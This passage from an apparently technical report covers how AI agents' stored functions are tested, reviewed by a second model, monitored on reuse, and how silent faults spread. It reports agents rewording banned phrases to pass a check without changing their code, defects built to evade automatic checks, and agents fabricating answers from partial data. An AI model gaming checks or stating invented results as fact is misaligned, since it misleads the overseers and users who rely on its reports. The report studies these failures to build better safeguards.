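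Property-based tests and worked examples complement each other. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 faulty solutions. Each kind caught 11, and together they caught 13. The researchers had first removed incorrect tests, which an automatic check before storage could not easily do.

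*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) reports 65 new bugs in ten established programs, all confirmed by the programs' maintainers. The model took most of its properties from the documentation, and most of the reported bugs were wrong results, not crashes. Some documented properties were hard to test because the behaviour they described didn't show in the program's output.

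### Planted defects and a second model's review

The most detailed test of a process for admitting new functions comes from astrophysics. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes agents that analyse data from IXPE, a satellite that measures the polarization of X-rays. When the agents need a function they don't have, one of them writes it, and the new function must pass two stages before any analysis can use it.

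The first stage consists of seven automatic checks:

- Each test gives the same outcome in two runs, and scientific functions have a test that compares two runs on real data.
- The function's own tests pass.
- The text contains none of 35 phrases that often accompany invented results, such as "dummy data" or "for now".
- The code has no empty placeholder functions or added binary data.
- Python can read the files.
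- A description and a test file are present.
- The pipeline has a record of the numbers and files that the function returns.

In the second stage, a model from a different company reads the code, the tests and the original instructions. Those instructions ask for property tests, such as checking that splitting the input and combining the results doesn't change the output, the same idea as the monthly totals. A function that passes goes into a working copy of the toolkit, and a person later decides whether to move it to the trusted version.

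Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit and sent each through both stages, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second model.

| Kind of defect | Planted | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by second model | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a listed phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, without a listed phrase | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong result, with a test that exposes it | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
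| Wrong result, with a test that misses it | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limit | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Designed to evade the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

The automatic checks let through 47 of the 65 defects, including all ten hidden limits. A hidden limit is a plausible fixed constant or an incomplete input that the function accepts as complete. Hidden limits resemble the hardcoded values and partial answers that cause silent wrong results.

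Whether automatic checks stop an error depends heavily on the tests. Zhou planted four errors, including an angle with the wrong sign and a confusion of degrees and radians, each once with a test that exposed it and once with a test that missed it. The checks stopped all four in the first case and none in the second. They also let through 11 other errors that had inadequate tests.

The second model rejected 46 of the remaining 47 defects. Another model judged from its stated reasons that 44 of the 46 rejections identified the planted defect, so most were not lucky guesses. The defect it missed was a test that checked nothing. The second model rejected that package in two later runs, so its verdicts can change between runs.

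Zhou then turned off one part of the process at a time. With either the phrase scan or the function's own tests off, no defect got through, because the second model's review caught what the missing check would have stopped. Without that review, 46 of the 65 defects got through.

The second model also found relevant faults in real use. One plotting function treated a missing catalogue file as an empty catalogue and reported success. In another session, the model flagged code that could reuse old output files.

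But the trial probably makes the second model look better than it is. Zhou took the 11 further errors from objections that reviewing models had raised in earlier analyses. Those models came from the same company, OpenAI, so all 11 were errors that such a model could find.

The study is also limited because one author built the toolkit, designed the checks and chose the defects, and because all the functions serve similar astronomical data. The figure of 47 out of 65 depends on the mix of defects, including six meant to evade the automatic checks, so it doesn't measure what share of natural faults would get through. One natural fault, in older code written by people, dropped the data from one of the satellite's detectors. A person reported it, not the checks.

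### The cost of false rejections

Zhou also submitted 69 changes without planted defects. All passed the automatic checks, but the second model rejected 40 of them (58%), saying mostly that the tests were incomplete. According to Zhou, most of the objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or the code, so calling these rejections "false" is somewhat harsh.

This model's approvals are more reliable than its rejections. If it checked 100 functions, ten of them faulty, then at the rates in the trial it would reject nearly all ten faulty functions and about 52 of the 90 good ones. Only about one in six rejected functions would be faulty, but the 38 or so approved functions would usually include no faulty ones.

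Zhou compared eight models in this role. Each model found between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 defect-free changes. The three GPT models found the most defects but also rejected the most defect-free changes. Zhou chose the strictest model because it found the most defects, and accepted its false rejections. Each false rejection requires another review and uses up one of the function's five attempts.

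In three of ten trials in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the same function, the second model still had an objection after the last allowed attempt, so no function was stored. The median cost was 82 dollars per trial. In a separate analysis, the second model rejected all five versions of a function, and the agents could report only eight of 14 measurements. Its objections concerned robustness, including the reuse of old output files, so the rejections may have been justified.

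The automatic checks also caused false rejections, but these were easy to fix. In the 252 sessions that Zhou logged while testing how agents write functions, the checks rejected 68 of 386 submissions. Of those 68, 52 contained a banned phrase, which the agent then reworded. An agent can therefore pass the phrase scan without changing what the code does.

Older models gave worse reasons for rejecting code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether a piece of code met its description, without running it. On one set of problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no, and 36% when it also had to explain its answer and repair the code. It accepted 2.4% of the faulty solutions in the first case and 0.6% in the second. Across all five models, nearly half of the reasons for rejecting correct code were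 broad claims of faulty logic, often without an example that could prove the claim wrong.

A reviewer that claims a wrong result should therefore have to name an input that produces it. The test program can then run the function on that input and compare the result with the contract. Jin and Chen propose a similar check that runs both the original code and the model's suggested repair on tests. If the reviewer objects that a test is missing, the simplest response is to add it.

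Adding tests can also cause more correct functions to be rejected, because tests written by a model can be wrong. If each test has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct function, at least one of ten independent tests will reject it about 40% of the time. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) saw a related effect when they used model-written tests to select training data. Requiring two passed tests instead of one improved the trained model, but requiring three or four made it worse again. Stricter selection removed a larger share of the difficult problems, and better tests helped more than additional ones. Too strict a check could likewise keep the complicated functions that would save the most work out of a library, although they did not test stored functions.

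The benefit of using a second model from another company is less clear. Zhou's reason is that models tend to favour their own output and may share blind spots. In five trials where both models came from OpenAI, the reviewer still rejected 2.8 versions per trial, as many as for any other model that wrote the code. The reviewer wasn't obviously lenient, but five trials can't show whether it missed the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

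### Storing the tests and the tested context

The tests are useful after admission, because the agent or a person can run them again when the code or the machine changes. The library entry should therefore include them, together with the conditions under which they passed. For the sales function, that record could look like this:

```json
{
  "function": "total_sales_for_month",
  "version": 3,
  "tests": "test_total_sales_for_month.py",
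  "result": "passed",
  "reviewed_by": "second model",
  "tested": {
    "python": "3.13",
    "systems": ["Ubuntu", "macOS"],
    "time_zones": ["Europe/London", "America/New_York"],
    "date_formats": ["%m/%d/%Y", "%d/%m/%Y"],
    "largest_file": "5,000 rows"
  },
  "not_tested": ["refunds", "amounts with decimals"]
}
```

The last line may be the most useful to a later caller. The protein function that failed on a placeholder had passed its admission check, but that check had covered only complete sequences. A note about this limit would have warned the next user.

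A test needs more than two possible results. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) recommends a separate checking program that reports "passed", "failed", "inconclusive" or "verifier error". A verifier error means that the check itself broke. Storing only functions marked "passed" then prevents the personal-assistant system's error of treating a broken check as a good result.

Zep's system never changes an admitted version of a skill. It creates a new version instead. This matters for test records too, because a record for version 3 doesn't show whether a version 4 with different code works.

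### How much testing a function deserves

Testing is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. A rough estimate of that harm is the product of four numbers: how often agents will call the function, the chance that it has a fault the test would find, the share of calls the fault affects, and the harm done by one wrong result.

The cost of an error can matter more than the number of calls in deciding whether a test is worthwhile. Suppose a test costs 2 dollars, the chance of a fault is 10%, and the fault would affect a quarter of the calls. If a wrong result costs 5 dollars, the test saves an average of 12.5 cents per call (0.10 × 0.25 × 5) and pays for itself after 16 calls. If a wrong result costs 500 dollars, because the agent places orders or sends payments, the test saves an average of 12.50 dollars per call and pays for itself with the first one. These numbers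 are invented, and measured fault rates for stored functions are scarce.

Testing costs vary widely. Wölflein and colleagues report that ToolMaker spent an average of $0.94 to create a function, including the runs in which it checked its own output. In Zhou's trials, median costs ranged from $6.50 to $82, depending on which model wrote the code. Calling a function on its own and changing its context take only computing time, so every function can go through those steps. Held-out inputs and a strict review are worth the money for functions that will run often or whose errors are expensive.

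A library can also store a function after little testing and test it more later. *Learning by Doing* labels a skill "provisional" while the evidence comes from a single group of attempts, and "corroborated" once it comes from at least two. Waiting for the second group before storing the skill would leave the agent without it until then. Later uses count as evidence only if something other than the agent's own report confirms the outcome.

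That last condition is essential when wrong results are silent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, notes that judging skills by how useful they prove to be is realistic and takes little effort, but may admit harmful skills before enough evidence has accumulated. A function that returns believable wrong numbers produces no evidence against it unless somebody checks them, so ten uses without a complaint cannot replace even one held-out test.

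When an agent writes a function, nobody knows how often it will be used. The library can therefore count the calls and require the remaining steps of the procedure after, for example, the third call. Functions that can spend money or change records should complete all the steps before their first reuse.

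## Checking results when a stored function is called again

Tests run before a function is stored cover only the contexts that somebody thought of. Experiments with deliberately broken tools suggest that agents often don't notice wrong values, so a library probably needs other checks when later tasks reuse the function.

### How often agents notice a wrong value

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a travel booking service and the controls of a car. Most of the 1,920 trials included one planned fault. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed input that made the tool reject the call. In the fourth kind, which was silent, the tool returned a value of the usual type with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

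A language model was then given each result and the agent's next message, but not whether there was a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's on 86% of the 92 trials that both judged.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
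| Correct value | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents also complained about more than a quarter of the correct results, so some of the 58.8% are probably false alarms that happened to fall on a wrong value. If false alarms were equally common in both groups, the agents recognised only about 44% of the wrong values (32.0 out of the remaining 73.2 points).

The rates for the three explicit errors were almost identical, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although each error calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay less attention to the content of a result. To recognise a wrong value, an agent must compare it with something it already knows, for example that a car can't hold more fuel than fits in its tank. A wrong April total of 400 doesn't contradict anything the agent knows.

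The study has some limits. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026. The rate for wrong values is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 46% to 71%.

The faults harmed the tasks less than one would expect from the detection rates. Even without a fault, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a silent wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered this rate, to 39.9%.

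However, this comparison covers only what the agent changed in the environment, such as files and bookings, not what it told the user. An agent that reads a wrong total and reports it to the user counts as having recovered, because it changed nothing in the environment. The result is therefore little evidence that agents recover when a function's output goes straight into an answer.

### Warnings and longer reasoning

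Telling the agent to check each result made no real difference when Kraishan added that instruction to the prompt for two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The detection rate for wrong values was 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

A warning worked better in an earlier experiment that later studies of silent tool errors build on. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator. The models often copied the wrong number, even for problems they could solve without a calculator. Telling them that the tool can make mistakes helped most of them. With this warning, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step.

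Kraishan suggests that the task explains the difference. Sun and colleagues' models judged a single result on request, while an agent has to notice the error partway through a longer plan. Also, only the earlier prompt told the model that the tool could be wrong.

Sun and colleagues also found that the size of an error poorly predicted whether a model would reject it. The number of changed characters mattered more, and rejections fell sharply when the correct answer was above a million. The models they tested are old, but the finding is a reason not to assume that an agent will catch the most damaging errors.

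Choosing a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it acts, may not help either. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. After a fault, the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat the result as a problem and 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Both groups recovered about equally often. The lower detection was clearest for Qwen, depended on the statistical method for Claude, and could be chance for DeepSeek, so it may not hold for other reasoning models.

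### Accepting faulty data on first contact

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied the answers that agents gave after a fault. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, and planned a fault for each of 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of these runs ended in a fabrication, a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent stated as fact. Not all of these fabrications were silent wrong results as this report uses the term, because many of the faults produced an explicit error.

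Runs ended in a fabrication more often when a tool returned only part of the data (38.3%) than when the system denied access to a file (15.3%). In most of the other runs where access was denied, the agent admitted that it had no answer. In one case of partial data, the agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

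Kaynar and colleagues then changed only the content of the faulty response. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, while an explicit refusal led to it in 16.0%, so the content was largely responsible for the fabrication.

An agent that invents an answer appears to accept the faulty data the first time it sees them and build its answer on them, rather than becoming confused after several failed attempts. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Too few agents repeated it more often to show whether that would have helped.

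Prompting agents to report missing data and never invent a value lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. It did not help when data was partial (38% before, 40% after), because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't detected.

Written reasoning did help in this study. When the researchers stopped the agents from writing out their thoughts before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This doesn't contradict Kraishan's result, because Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without written reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared separately trained models and asked all of them to work step by step.

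### Noticing an error and still getting the answer wrong

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on half-finished e-commerce tasks. When an earlier step had supplied a wrong value, the models noticed it in only 21% to 34% of runs. They solved 72% to 83% of the tasks when given the correct value and 28% to 40% when given the wrong one. The noticing rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because *RITE* counted an error as noticed only if the agent also acted on its suspicion.

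When models noticed the error, they solved 66% of the runs in which they called the source of the value again and 39% of the runs in which they didn't. An extra step that made three models question every result led them to notice more errors and call the source more often, but their success rate improved only a little.

In this benchmark, a second call to the source never returned the wrong value again, and most often it returned the right one. But a stored function with a bug will usually return the same wrong value every time, so an agent that suspects an error needs another way to get the answer.

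### Checks made by code

An automated check runs on every call, whether or not the agent suspects an error. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that derives contracts for tool outputs from recorded calls. The program looks for simple rules and keeps a rule only if every recorded result obeys it and there are enough examples.

| Rule | Evidence required | Example of a violation |
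|---|---|---|
| An input reappears unchanged in the result | 2 calls | The agent asks about flight 12 and gets flight 21 |
| A number is always positive | 3 results | A price of −5 |
| A field has one of a few known values | 4 results with at most 8 different values | An unknown order status |
| Two numbers follow a fixed linear formula | 4 results with at least 3 different values | A subtotal that doesn't fit the number of items |
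| One date never comes before another | 2 results | A return flight before the departure |

Other rules record which fields a result contains and what type each one has. For the main test, the program derived about 15,000 rules from 400 fault-free workflows in under two seconds, without calling a model. It never tested a workflow against rules derived from that same workflow.

After each call, the program compares the result with the rules. If the result breaks a rule, the program passes the result to the agent unchanged and adds a note that names the rule and lists tools that could supply the same information. The agent then decides what to do.

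On 80 difficult tasks with silent faults, four models completed 10.9% of their runs without these notes and 28.1% with them. The list of alternative tools seems to explain the gain. In a later experiment, a general warning on every result had no measurable effect, but adding the list to the same warning raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. For a stored function, a similar note could suggest writing new code or asking the user, although the experiments didn't include that option.

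In a separate audit, the rules caught about 80% of silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.4% of correct results. These faults may have suited the rules, so Panthi and Abdelfattah ran a harder test with eight kinds of fault modelled on Wu's incidents. Whoever wrote the faults had not seen the rules. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent, the program caught 35 of 76 faults:

- 25 of 30 that broke a rule about separate values, such as a number in the wrong field
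- 6 of 27 that changed the content of plausible text
- 4 of the remaining 19

A rule that prices must be positive can't detect a paragraph that describes the wrong company. The program also missed all eight faults that cut off part of a result, presumably because the rest still satisfied the rules.

Kaynar and colleagues found the same weakness in a different kind of check. Their code confirms that the main numbers in an answer appear in some tool's output, and it recomputes sums from the rows the agent received. With a final check that used only code, the fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.4% overall, but for partial data it was 40.7%, slightly higher than without the check. If the agent receives only half the rows and adds them correctly, the total passes. To catch this error, the code needs the expected number of rows.

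Task completion is a poor measure of whether such checks work. In the test based on Wu's incidents, Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace the wrong value in 122 runs that had no notes. It reached a later call or the final answer in 27 of them, and the benchmark still counted 17 of those 27 as successful.

A second model that checks the results can't make up for information missing from a tool's output. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research system whose tools worked correctly but whose output left out facts such as a limit on the number of results. In one test, the checking models accepted all 90 of 90 incorrect answers. Once the tool's output included the missing facts, they rejected all 90.

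### A procedure for each reuse

No single check catches every kind of fault, so the following procedure combines five. None of the studies tested it as a whole.

| Step | Example of a fault it catches | Example of a fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the present context with the recorded one | A Python version with different rounding | A condition that nobody recorded |
| 2. Check the inputs | A missing column | A Celsius temperature that would also be possible in kelvin |
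| 3. Run a case with a known answer | A software update that broke the function | A problem that occurs only with the new input |
| 4. Check the output | A negative price | A believable wrong number |
| 5. Recompute by an independent route | A believable wrong number | An error that both routes share |

The library record for the sales function lists the conditions under which its tests passed. A program can compare these conditions with those of the new call.

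| Condition | Library record | New call | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python version | 3.13 | 3.14 | Run the stored tests again |
| Date format | Month first and day first | Unknown | Find out before the call |
| Largest file | 5,000 rows | 40,000 rows | Test a file of that size |
| Refunds | Not tested | Two negative amounts | Add a test with refunds |

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, a program that extracts the conditions a skill depends on from its documents and compares them with current conditions before the agent uses the skill. It checks only values that affect how the skill works, which should avoid alarms about harmless changes. Jiang and colleagues report that most current systems have no such early check, and they suggest monitoring how a skill's results change over time.

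**Checking the inputs.** Code can't always tell which reading of an input is right, but it can sometimes recognise that two readings are possible. This function does so for dates such as 03/04/2026:

```python
def date_order_is_unclear(dates):
    return all(int(d[:2]) <= 12 and int(d[3:5]) <= 12 for d in dates)
```

For the British file with three rows, the test returns `True`, so the agent has to ask. For the file with the sale on 14/04/2026, it returns `False`, and the date parser will reject the wrong format. No similar test works for the gas function, because 56.85 could be a temperature in either unit, so the caller has to state the unit and where it came from.

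**Running a case with a known answer.** Before the real call, the program runs the function on an input from its stored tests. For example, the American sales file should still give 250 for April. The test should run in the same session and on the same machine as the real call, or it may miss an error caused by a difference between sessions or machines. For a function that queries a database, the known case can be a record certain to exist. Singh and colleagues recommend testing tools at deployment and at regular intervals, which also suits functions too slow to test before every call.

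Running a known case before the real call can cause an error if the function keeps data in memory between calls. In the function that counts each order once, the known case would leave its order numbers in the set, and the real call would then skip any order with one of those numbers. Running the known case again after the real call exposes the fault, because the function then returns 0.

**Checking the output.** A bare total of 400 passes any sensible range check. The function can make its result easier to check by also returning what it read:

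```json
{
  "status": "complete",
  "total": 400,
  "rows_read": 3,
  "rows_counted": 1,
  "first_date": "2026-03-04",
  "last_date": "2026-05-04"
}
```

If the shop exported only April and May, the date in March shows that something is wrong, because the first date would be 3 April in the correct format. The row count can also reveal an error if the program knows how many rows the shop exported. Derived rules like those of Panthi and Abdelfattah can run at this point too, but a rule based on past months, such as "the total is always positive", may raise a false alarm in a month with many refunds.

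An agent can check a stored function's result by recomputing it with a method that doesn't rely on the assumption being tested. Calling the same function again tests almost nothing. New code from the same model may catch a programming mistake but still read the day and month in the wrong order. If the function processes a shop's records, the shop's own monthly report is a better comparison. If the two results differ, either could be wrong, so the agent should report the disagreement rather than pick one.

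This last step often takes as much work as solving the task from scratch, so it makes sense mainly before payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, or when many later results will depend on the value. The other steps need little more than computing time.

### What carries over to functions that agents wrote

The experiments above mostly corrupted tools the researchers had supplied. A stored function returns its result to the agent in much the same form as those tools, so agents will probably overlook plausible wrong values from their own functions too. Checks on inputs and outputs work the same way whoever wrote the code. Recovery is harder to predict, because the wrong value appeared only once in Kraishan's study and in *RITE*.

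Contracts derived from recorded results carry over less well to stored functions. Panthi and Abdelfattah's method assumes that the recorded results were correct. If a stored function has been wrong since its first call, the derived rules will describe its wrong results and accept more of them. A new function also has few recorded calls to learn from, so its first contract has to come from the task it is meant to do.

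The closest evidence about agents' own code comes from *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program in stages. After making an error in one stage, the agents failed to notice it in 94.9% of the stages that followed. Of the stages that ended with the agents' own tests passing, only 52.7% also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. However, these agents were editing a growing program rather than calling a finished function, and some of the errors stopped the code from compiling rather than silently giving wrong results.

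Agents also don't always fix the errors they find. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten agents checked almost every solution they produced, but fixed an error only about half the time when a check correctly exposed it.

It is still unclear whether agents trust their own functions more than supplied tools. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models often rate an action or a piece of code more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own, especially if they have just produced it. But an agent usually calls a stored function in a new conversation, where it may not recognise the function as its own. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that models asked to pick out their own code relied mostly on surface features and tended to choose the longer solution. The bias could therefore be weaker for stored functions, but neither study tested them.

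Agents may also keep calling a stored function out of habit. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gave two models several groups of equivalent tools and then, without notice, changed which group worked. Calls to the other groups returned a visible failure, yet in some runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly ever used the working group after the change. An agent has even less reason to switch when its usual function fails silently.

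An agent can read the code of a stored function, unlike that of most outside services, so it could check for assumptions such as a fixed date format before each call. Researchers could test whether this helps by planting faults in an agent-written library and comparing agents that see the code with agents that see only the descriptions.

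## How one faulty function spreads errors, and how that compares with a crash

Suppose the library holds a version of the monthly sales function that always reads dates as month first. It returns 400 instead of 300 for the British shop's April file, and nobody notices. If the agent had written the code for that task alone, the mistake would affect only that total and whatever people did with it. In a library, it can reach many other tasks, sometimes without the function being called again.

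### Four routes from one fault

The error spreads most directly when an agent calls the faulty function again. A second British shop sends a short file, and the function misreads its dates too. The two wrong totals go to different people, so nobody sees both.

The fault can also spread through other functions. Suppose a stored function calculates a salesperson's commission as 5% of the monthly total. It calls the sales function, gets 400, and returns 20 instead of 15. Someone who reads the commission function's code will find no mistake in it.

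A third route is saved data. The agent writes the 400 into a file of past sales, and a year later another task reads that file to decide how much stock to order for April. The file still contains 400 even if someone has since repaired the function.

Finally, the agent can copy code from the faulty function into a new one. For example, when it needs a function for monthly refunds, it may copy the line with `"%m/%d/%Y"` from the sales function. Fixing the original doesn't fix the copy. The agent may also use the old function to test a new one. If it writes a faster version that reads the British dates correctly and returns 300, a test that uses the old result as the expected value will fail. If the agent then changes the new code until the test passes, it reintroduces the error.

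A crash can follow the same routes, but it leaves an error message where the silent fault leaves a number.

| Route | Silent wrong result | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Another call | Another wrong total | Another error message |
| A function that calls the faulty one | A wrong commission | Stops too, unless it catches the exception |
| Saved data | 400 stays in the file | The file gets no total |
| Copied code | The copy misreads dates as well | The copy stops at the first similar file |
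| A test based on the old result | Rejects correct code | Has no result to compare with |

### How many wrong results come before discovery

Let *q* be the share of calls that fall outside the context in which the function is correct, and let *d* be the chance that somebody notices and reports a given wrong result. Suppose *d* is the same for every wrong result, independent of the others, and let *N* be the average number of wrong results up to and including the first one reported. The first wrong result counts as one, and with probability 1 − *d* nobody reports it, in which case an average of *N* more follow. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *d*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*d*. Because only a share *q* of calls produces a wrong result, it takes an average of 1/(*qd*) calls to get the first report.

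| Kind of failure | q | d | Failures until discovery | Calls until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Silent | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20 | 100 |
| Silent, in a rare context | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20 | 2,000 |

The number of wrong results before discovery doesn't depend on q, the share of calls that the fault affects. A fault that affects one call in a hundred causes as many wrong results as one that affects one call in five, but over a much longer time. The rarer fault does less harm only if agents stop using the function before the fault is discovered.

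Individual faults vary widely around these averages. With d = 0.05, half of all faults are reported within 14 wrong results, but about 8% are still unreported after 50.

Assuming a constant d is also optimistic, because some faults are much harder to see than others. Suppose half of the faulty functions have a d of 0.09 and half have a d of 0.01. The average d is still 0.05, but the average number of wrong results rises from 20 to about 56, because the faults that are harder to see last much longer.

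An agent that notices a wrong value can write new code for its own task and leave the library unchanged, so the next agent gets the same wrong value. This is why d could be as low as 0.05 even though agents in the detection experiments noticed very roughly a fifth to a half of wrong values. An agent can work around a crash in the same way, so d is close to 1 for a crash only if the system records errors and somebody reads the record.

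### One shared error or many separate ones

A library repeats its mistakes, but new code can be wrong each time, so the expected number of errors can be the same. Suppose one agent writes new code for each of 100 tasks, with a 5% chance of an error each time. Another agent stores a single function and uses it for all 100 tasks, with a 5% chance that the function is wrong in every one. The standard deviation in the next table measures how far the number of errors typically lies from its average.

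| | New code for each task | One stored function |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| Chance of no errors | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance of more than 10 errors | About 1% | 5% |
| Chance of 100 errors | Practically zero | 5% |

For new code, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. For the stored function it is 100 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 21.8, because the function gets either all the tasks right or none.

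The better pattern depends on how the harm grows with the number of errors. A company that can correct five wrong invoices a month, but not a hundred, is safer with new code each time. If the 100 results go into a single table that is useless unless every entry is right, the stored function is far better, because it produces a perfect table 95% of the time.

Real cases lie between these extremes. A stored function is often wrong only in some contexts. If it has a 25% chance of a fault that affects a fifth of the tasks, the expected number of errors is still five, but the standard deviation is about 8.9. Errors in new code aren't fully independent either, because the same model writes it each time and may repeat its mistakes.

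Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence that a result is correct when they share functions. Suppose two agents report the same April total. If each wrote its own code, with an independent 5% chance of error, both would be wrong 0.25% of the time. Even if two wrong totals always matched, an agreed total would be wrong less than 0.3% of the time. If both agents called the same stored function with the same inputs, they would agree whether it was right or wrong, so the chance of error would remain 5%. Adding ten more agents that use the same library would not reduce it. A system that takes the majority answer from several agents therefore loses much of its protection against errors when they share functions.

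Repairing a shared function once corrects every future call. Suppose the stored function is wrong in every task, d is 0.05, and somebody repairs it as soon as a wrong result is reported. It then causes about 20 errors in the 100 tasks instead of 100. Since there is only a 5% chance that the function is faulty, the expected number of errors falls from five to about one. If the agent writes new code for each task, the expected number is still five, because correcting one answer doesn't change the code it writes for the next task.

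This advantage depends on discovering the fault. If d is 0.001, the expected number of errors falls only to 4.8, because the repair comes too late for most of the tasks.

### A sign error behind five retractions

Code written by people has caused the same problem. Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute used an in-house program to analyse X-ray measurements and work out the shapes of proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. According to the retraction notice quoted in *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*, the program changed the sign of the differences between paired measurements. Those differences distinguish a structure from its mirror image, so the program produced mirror images of the real structures.

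Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, reports that Chang published the first structure in 2001, then used that structure and the program in four more studies. The error spread through both the reused code and a saved result. In December 2006, Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) retracted three papers in *Science*, and two more retractions were due in other journals. Other papers had cited the five studies 729 times, although that number doesn't show how many of them relied on the wrong structures.

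The error also harmed researchers who never used the program. Gregory Petsko, whose article in *Genome Biology* is quoted in *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007), wrote that other laboratories had spent five years interpreting their data with the wrong structures. Some could not publish their results because they seemed to contradict Chang's, and at least one researcher had a grant application rejected for a similar reason. Correct results looked wrong because people compared them with faulty ones, as in the test that rejects the correct April total.

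Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that he knew the first structure was wrong but couldn't prove why. The problem became clear only in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a detailed structure of a related protein. Chang said of his program, "I didn't question it then." If the program had crashed on the first set of measurements, he would have had to look at the code before publishing anything.

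### What experiments have measured

The following four studies each cover part of how a silent fault in a stored function affects later tasks, but none planted such a fault and followed it through those tasks. Two of them mainly tested written instructions rather than stored functions.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) followed one wrong input through a single task. Seven models each did every task twice, looking up simulated weather reports, calendar entries and patient records. In one run, a program replaced a value in the model's first tool call, for example London with Manchester or one patient's number with another's. The new value was valid, so the tool returned a correct result for the wrong question. A stored function does the same when the agent calls it with the wrong file.

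Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% when a call was altered. In many of these runs, the altered call failed for other reasons or never ran. In the 376 pairs where it ran without errors, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, and two thirds of the tasks that the model had solved without the change ended in a wrong answer. The models rarely recovered by repeating the call with the right value. The result for the 376 pairs is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because Gurram selected them by what happened after the change.

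The study also shows how easily a reviewer can miss such errors. Gurram's main figures come from a program that checked answers against the correct tool results. Three language models also judged the answers, using only a short description of each task. By their majority verdict, the share of wrong answers rose by 2.5 points, compared with 22 in the program's check. If a person or a model checks only that an answer fits the request, d may be very low.

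These were mostly older models, and Gurram's setup didn't show them which inputs each tool expected, which helps explain why they failed so often even without the change. Earlier versions of the paper gave a probability of about 62% that an error spreads, but Gurram has withdrawn that figure because the scoring did not measure whether errors spread.

In SkillCraft, Chen and colleagues compared a flat library of executable functions, which could call only the supplied tools, with a nested one, whose functions could also call other saved functions, up to ten levels deep.

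| Model | Library | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 87% | 1.23 million |
| GPT-5.2 | Flat | 90% | 0.26 million |
| GPT-5.2 | Nested | 79% | 0.60 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 94% | 1.36 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flat | 96% | 0.40 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nested | 96% | 0.63 million |

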